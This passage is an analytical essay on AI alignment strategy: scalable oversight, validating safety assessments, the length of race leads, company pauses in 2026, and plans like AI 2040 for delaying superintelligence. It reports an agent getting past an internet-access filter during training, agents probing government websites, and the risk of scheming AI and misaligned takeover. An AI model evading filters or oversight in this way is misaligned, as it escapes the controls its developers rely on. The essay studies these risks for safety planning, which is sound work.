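Developers can't directly train a model on tasks that people judge badly, because it would learn people's mistakes from their scores. They could instead train it on related tasks with reliable answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn enough about models to design a new test that reveals dishonesty.

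This could work, because predicting many results may require a good understanding of why models behave as they do, and that would help the agent design tests. But the agent might learn only how models behave in existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty very well, the agent could predict their results very accurately and still have the wrong idea of honesty. To find out whether its skill at prediction carried over to designing tests, the team would have to judge the agent's new tests, which the team could not do reliably in the first place.

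Some people expect the problem to go away as developers train models on a wider range of checkable tasks. They point out that models already write well, though nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train models on human ratings or have the models criticise themselves. Success at writing therefore shows little about tasks where human ratings mislead.

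Kirgis and colleagues' agents are slight evidence against this hope, since their skill at engineering did not make them good at interpreting failed experiments. Mythos 5.2 did well on METR's month-long research tasks, but METR could presumably tell when a task was solved. As of May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues thought considerable effort had brought minimal progress in training agents for tasks that are hard to supervise.

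They see two ways forward. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it, so that nobody needs to judge the final task. The other is to get better at judging the final task, at least often enough to test whether the training carried over. Carlsmith mentions a related possibility, training an AI to imitate a researcher so closely that people could trust it as they trust the researcher. This might avoid the scoring problem, but alignment is a young field and no single researcher has produced much work to imitate.

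### Using AI to help the judges

Scalable oversight is meant to improve people's judgement directly. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won. The argument for a false answer should have a weak step, and the opponent has a reason to find it, so the person may need to examine only that step. Other methods divide a large question into smaller ones, have people or AI systems answer those, and combine the answers.

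Leike had some encouraging results by 2022. A model that was not superhuman helped people find 50% more flaws in written answers than they found unaided. In the same research, the gap between the flaws a model could recognise and the flaws it would mention was surprisingly small, although it did not shrink in larger models. In an undated talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew how well the various proposals for scalable oversight worked, and that he wanted to build prototypes to find out.

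Later evidence is mixed. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study caught many of the real problems, but the agents did not run better experiments as a result. The method that gave Wen and colleagues disappointing results on Claude Sonnet 4 was an attempt at scalable oversight.

Bowkis and colleagues note that, with existing methods, dividing a hard question doesn't always produce easy ones. A judge might still have to decide how much an experiment on one deliberately flawed model reveals about whether Agent N+1 is scheming, and experts could disagree about that. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a crowd of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if the paper were split into small pieces and AI debaters argued over it. He thinks the prospects are better for research that is only as good as top human experts' work, which may be all a hurried team needs at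 first.

The remaining gap is how to combine the answers. Debate suits logical arguments, because one broken step breaks the conclusion, but a safety assessment involves many probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. In the ten-paper example, judges could correctly approve every paper and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of 5,000 if the method treated their verdicts as independent. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method handles these dependencies satisfactorily. They propose developing new methods and testing how much these help non-specialists judge hard questions with interdependent evidence.

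### Why trial and error helps less here

Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments kept contradicting it, and they had decades to change their minds. Errors are harder to correct in fields such as psychology, where ideas are hard to test decisively, and a field can become less reliable over time. Errors in alignment may also cause harm before anyone corrects them, because the most decisive test of a safety assessment is to deploy the system.

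In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is roughly what science usually gets. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing beforehand. They can study small examples of alignment failures, and they can't yet meet the standards they already have for understanding models. He thinks the real problem is that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until too late. This differs from most engineering, where a product that doesn't work stops selling.

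Even if Christiano is right that useful experiments are available, a hurried team still has to choose to run them, accept the results, and decide which small examples resemble the real danger. The team must do this without a failed product to settle disagreements, so the problem is partly one of discipline.

### What a developer would have to show

Before relying on a safety assessment, a developer would need evidence that its assessments are usually right. Its track record would be too short to provide this. To be 95% confident that less than 1% of the systems it rates as safe turn out to be dangerous, the developer would need about 300 independent cases without a failure (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), and no company has had close to 300 generations of models. The developer would have to test its people and methods on other questions with known answers.

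Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions. Some tasks are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, so researchers can test whether an oversight method helps non-specialists reach the specialist's answer. Other questions come from research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so the researchers already know the results but the agents can't have read them. Success on either kind would be good evidence that a method works for questions of similar difficulty, though alignment may include harder ones.

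The developer should also know how many errors its reviewers miss. Bowkis's group proposes telling one set of agents to hide errors in a body of research, then having people look for them with AI help. If the reviewers find 45 of 50 planted errors and also find 90 real ones, a simple estimate is that there were 100 real errors and about 10 remain. That estimate assumes real errors are no harder to find than planted ones. If training has already removed the errors that people notice, the real ones are probably harder to find, so 10 is probably too low.

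Finally, the developer would have to list the assumptions behind its assessment and recalculate the risk as if each one in turn were false. In the ten-paper example, this would show that one assumption accounts for nearly all the remaining 9%. The team could then test that assumption, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, instead of asking its agents for another favourable paper.

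## How much time and effort the team would get

Testing an assumption before relying on it takes time, and a developer in a race has to take that time out of its lead. A company six months ahead can stop for six months before its rival draws level. It can also slow down without stopping. Let *L* be the lead in months, *v* the leader's speed as a fraction of its full speed, and *w* the rival's speed on the same scale. The rival gains *w* − *v* months every month, so the lead lasts

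*L / (w − v)* months.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | How long a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months |
| Stopped | Half | 12 months |
| Half | 60% | 5 years |
| Stopped | Stopped | No limit |

The leader loses six months of progress whether it goes at half speed for a year or stops for six months. The rival's speed matters much more, and the leader may be able to influence it somewhat. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo says that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If a rival got 80% of its speed from copying the leader, it would fall to 60% of full speed when the leader fell to half, and the lead would last five years instead of one (fourth row). But a Chinese company can copy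 any American company that hasn't slowed down, so a developer can't get this benefit by slowing down alone.

"Six months behind" can also mean two different things once AI speeds up research. It can mean that the rival reaches each milestone six months after the leader, which gives the leader a six-month head start however fast both are moving. Or it can mean that the rival is missing six months' worth of ordinary human research, which it could make up within a month, as in the earlier example of a rival with fast AI help. Kokotajlo is thinking of the first meaning when he warns that a company only six months behind in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, could be extremely far behind in ability. The leader might then have by far the strongest system in the world but only six months to align it.

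### Measuring the lead

Outsiders can compare only the models that companies have released or described. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that scores two points below the best one is about seven weeks behind.

The leading model also changes quickly. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Open models, which anyone can download, were further behind. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and said this put it ahead of the other leading open models.

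These figures suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has much of a lead over the other, but they are a poor measure of how long either could stop. A company that holds back its best model for safety reasons looks further behind than it is. A general index may also fail to measure the abilities that matter most for automating research, and it doesn't count the chips a company has for running its systems. A company that caught up by copying the leader might struggle to keep advancing if the leader stopped publishing.

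### When to use the lead

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice from Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. They call it a very rough draft. They recommend that the company keep building until its systems are capable enough to take over AI research and technical safety work, then pause and spend most of the lead making them trustworthy enough to be given that work.

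The main reason to pause this late is that the team gets more help from AI in each month of the pause. A company with a six-month lead might pause for five of those months. If AI made alignment research four times faster, the team would complete 20 months' worth of unaided work, compared with seven and a half if the company had paused earlier, when research was only 1.5 times faster. Pausing later would also let the researchers study systems much closer to the ones they are worried about.

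The team leaves the last month of its six-month lead to the AI systems. After handover, they still have to align their own successors and either stay ahead of competitors or find a way to hold them back. If the team spent the whole lead on preparation, it would hand over just as a less careful rival caught up.

Waiting also means running a more dangerous system before the safety work is finished. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this risk to get more time at the later stage, but they would stop earlier if the company could no longer control its systems or if it had an unusually large lead. They would also use AI labour during the build-up to gain more time. For example, AI systems could design equipment to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, or demonstrate dangers to persuade governments to act.

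They don't expect companies to follow the plan. They think companies will probably scale up too quickly and hand over too late because people will want to stay involved even when they are too slow to follow what is happening. They write that even if a company did follow the plan, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

### How long developers have stopped

The incidents of summer 2026 led both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Less than a week later it began rolling out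 Astra.

Anthropic's pause was narrower and did not stop all training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was the broadest. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

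So companies will stop valuable work when something has visibly gone wrong, even with close competitors. That is better than many critics would have predicted. But two weeks is 5% to 23% of the two-to-nine-month lead that Greenblatt imagines a company using. The condition for restarting in September was better safeguards, which a company can put in place without learning whether its models are aligned. A hurried team would need its company to stop for much longer, possibly when there had been no incident and audits looked good.

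### Whether the AI labour would go to alignment

Even a long pause helps only if the company puts its AI systems to work on alignment. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. A company that thinks this is the right use of its human researchers will probably use its AI researchers the same way. When the first human-level systems arrive, the nearest rival will be a few months behind at most. The company can then say, as it does today, that it would like to do more safety work but can't risk falling behind, and it could keep saying so until its systems were too powerful to stop.

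Companies might answer that today's models are far from dangerous and that their priorities will change when the danger is close. The pauses of 2026 give this some support, since OpenAI became more cautious as its models did more damage. But a company that means to change its priorities later could show it by changing them somewhat now. OpenAI tried this by promising computing power to its Superalignment team, but Kahn's sources said it did not keep the promise.

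A better reply is that a small share of the labour may be enough. Suppose a company always gives 5% of its research labour to alignment. As AI multiplies the total, it also multiplies the alignment work, so alignment gets more labour just as it gets harder. Let *a* be the share that goes to alignment, *C* the capability work needed for the next step, and *A* the alignment work needed to make that step safe. If AI speeds up both kinds of work equally, alignment keeps pace as long as

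*a / (1 − a) ≥ A / C*.

The total amount of labour doesn't appear in this condition, so a million AI researchers would not change the result. If alignment gets 5% of the labour, the left side is 1/19, so alignment keeps up if making a step safe takes at most 1/19 of the work of making the step. A 20% share would raise the limit to 1/4. With a 50% share, alignment would keep up even if making a step safe took as much work as making the step.

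If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor *s*ₐ and capability research by *s*꜀, the left side must be multiplied by *s*ₐ/*s*꜀. People who are optimistic about a small share expect this ratio to be above one, because a shortage of chips should slow capability research more than alignment research. The earlier example, in which capability research went 6.9 times faster and alignment research 2.3 times faster, gives a ratio of one third. With a 5% share, the team could then keep up only if making each step safe took at most 1/57 as much work as the step itself. Nobody knows *A*/*C*, and it probably changes from one step to the next, so a fixed share could be ample for years and then far too little.

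Staff may push their employers towards caution. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He would also like the government to limit the proportion of computing power that companies use for research, for instance to 20%, leaving the rest to serve customers. This would slow capability research without requiring any work on alignment, so the share of effort that goes to alignment would still matter.

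The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, the companies and the AI systems. In one of them, the AI systems of several companies told everyone they could that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, because otherwise a competitor would win. A game is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but honest advice from an AI system can't help a company that overrules it.

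### Proposals for more time

Several people have proposed ways to get more time than one company's lead would give.

| Proposal | Time for caution | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2–9 months | The leading company |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1–3 years | The US government |
| Amodei's proposal | An extra year or two | AI companies, then governments |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | About 10 years | Many governments together |
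| AI 2040: Plan A | About 10 years | The US and China first, then others |

Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that the risk of AI takeover would be 7% with the cooperation described in his Plan A and 75% in Plan E, which has the least political will. The extra time accounts for only part of that gap, because a world willing to wait ten years would probably also spend more on safety and be more careful about what it deployed.

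Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Outside evaluators could help check that companies are keeping to a pause, but they don't create one. The extra time depends mostly on the other two proposals, which no company can deliver alone.

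The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt are among its authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Like *AI 2027*, it is a story told year by year, but it describes what they think should happen. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

The deal has four principles. Governments forbid rapid explosions in which AI automates AI research. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train their models, but keep their customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries can then catch up, so no one project has an overwhelming lead. Finally, each side can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. Each country regulates its own companies and watches what the others do, so there is no world regulator.

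### What a decade would be for

Kokotajlo thinks the idea of solving alignment in three months is absurd. He thinks it will probably take more than a year, mainly because tests may not reveal hidden failures in time. Developers may also have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps with a different design, and each restart would add time.

Making AI systems safer may also make them less efficient. Suppose a model that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much computing power as one that reasons in an unreadable form. Kokotajlo points out that if the world's computing power is growing tenfold every year or two, a developer willing to wait that long can use the readable model. A company with a six-month lead would have to choose between readable reasoning and staying ahead.

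In the scenario, alignment work goes through four stages during the 2030s:

1. Companies have AI systems from several different developers monitor each other's work, while teams train other systems to try to defeat the monitoring.
2. Researchers change the training, see how this affects the models, and look inside them to learn why. After a few years they have systems at the level of top human experts that are honest and cooperative, and they understand fairly well how the training produced this.
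3. Those systems can't yet be trusted in every situation, but they aren't scheming, so people put vast numbers of them to work on alignment.
4. The systems look for designs that people can prove safe, or at least understand far better than today's.

This plan is alignment bootstrapping with time for the first step. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could finish in a few years. If they failed, the governments could extend the pause, which is probably the plan's biggest advantage over a rushed handover. By contrast, the team in the *AI 2027* slowdown had six months and had to deploy whatever it had.

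Kokotajlo says people at MIRI expect Plan A to fail at the second stage, when officials approve systems that only seem aligned. He thinks the plan is most likely to fail in roughly this way, especially in the first few years, before regulators and scientists have much experience.

The tabletop exercises suggest that time is not enough by itself. About ten of the 100 games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems weren't allowed to do automated alignment research, so the players made little progress in several years. Then a new US administration lifted the limits, companies raced ahead, and misaligned systems took over.

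*AI 2040* puts the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if they do, there is "something like 15% chance of total catastrophe", though his co-authors' figures differ. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still prefers Plan A to the present race, in which he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

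His 15% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 7%, which covers only AI takeover. Both numbers are personal judgements, and people who write a plan may well be too hopeful about it.

### The case against waiting

A decade's delay would postpone any cures and wealth that advanced AI would bring. Someone who thinks current alignment methods are nearly good enough will see little benefit in waiting. Kokotajlo replies that most of the benefits of AI don't require superintelligence. In his scenario, governments allow AI at the level of top experts in the 2030s, and the economy roughly doubles every year. He believes that even if progress stopped now, today's models would change the world about as much as the internet did, though it might take 20 years. His reply weakens the objection a good deal, but it doesn't help people who would die of diseases that only a smarter system could cure in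 time.

The more common objection is that a careful developer that slows down will lose the lead to a careless one. This is a strong argument against one developer stopping on its own. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a company that chooses to be overtaken, puts everything into safety research, and gives the results to whoever is ahead. Doing this would also show governments that the company took the danger seriously. One objection is that the new leader might ignore the research, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this argument is suspiciously convenient for companies that want to stay ahead. They think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to adopt such a plan.

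The objection is weaker against an agreement that binds the rivals too. Under Plan A, the United States keeps its advantage in computing power, and each side can see whether the other is cheating. Kokotajlo expects about 99% of the relevant computing power to be in large data centres that countries could declare, so a secret project using smuggled chips would be much slower. Since publishing the scenario, he has come to think the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. This would help China catch up slightly, but he thinks China would take the request more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices.

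If a deal collapsed, companies would go back to racing with perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips, and the intelligence explosion would be faster than if nobody had waited. The plan therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy, either by giving the rival control of switches that can destroy them or by building them in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo admits that the two sides might never agree on who may destroy what.

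Some people would rather shut down AI development completely. Kokotajlo has some sympathy with them but doubts that a shutdown would last, because a new president could end it before researchers had made any progress. He also worries that a secret project would eventually get ahead of everyone else if the open projects stopped.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government would probably take over the AI companies if it believed that superintelligence was coming and was this dangerous, and would have no reason to make a deal with China if it didn't. Kokotajlo answers doubts about feasibility by saying that people in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed more of the world.

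The time might also come too late. In the scenario the deal begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. He says governments could start at once by sending inspectors to data centres to check that the chips were switched off. The chips would earn nothing until there were data centres that other countries could monitor, and he estimates that a crash programme to build these would take six to eighteen months. If companies developed the monitoring equipment now, which he thinks would cost less than $10 billion, most data centres could keep serving customers when a slowdown began.
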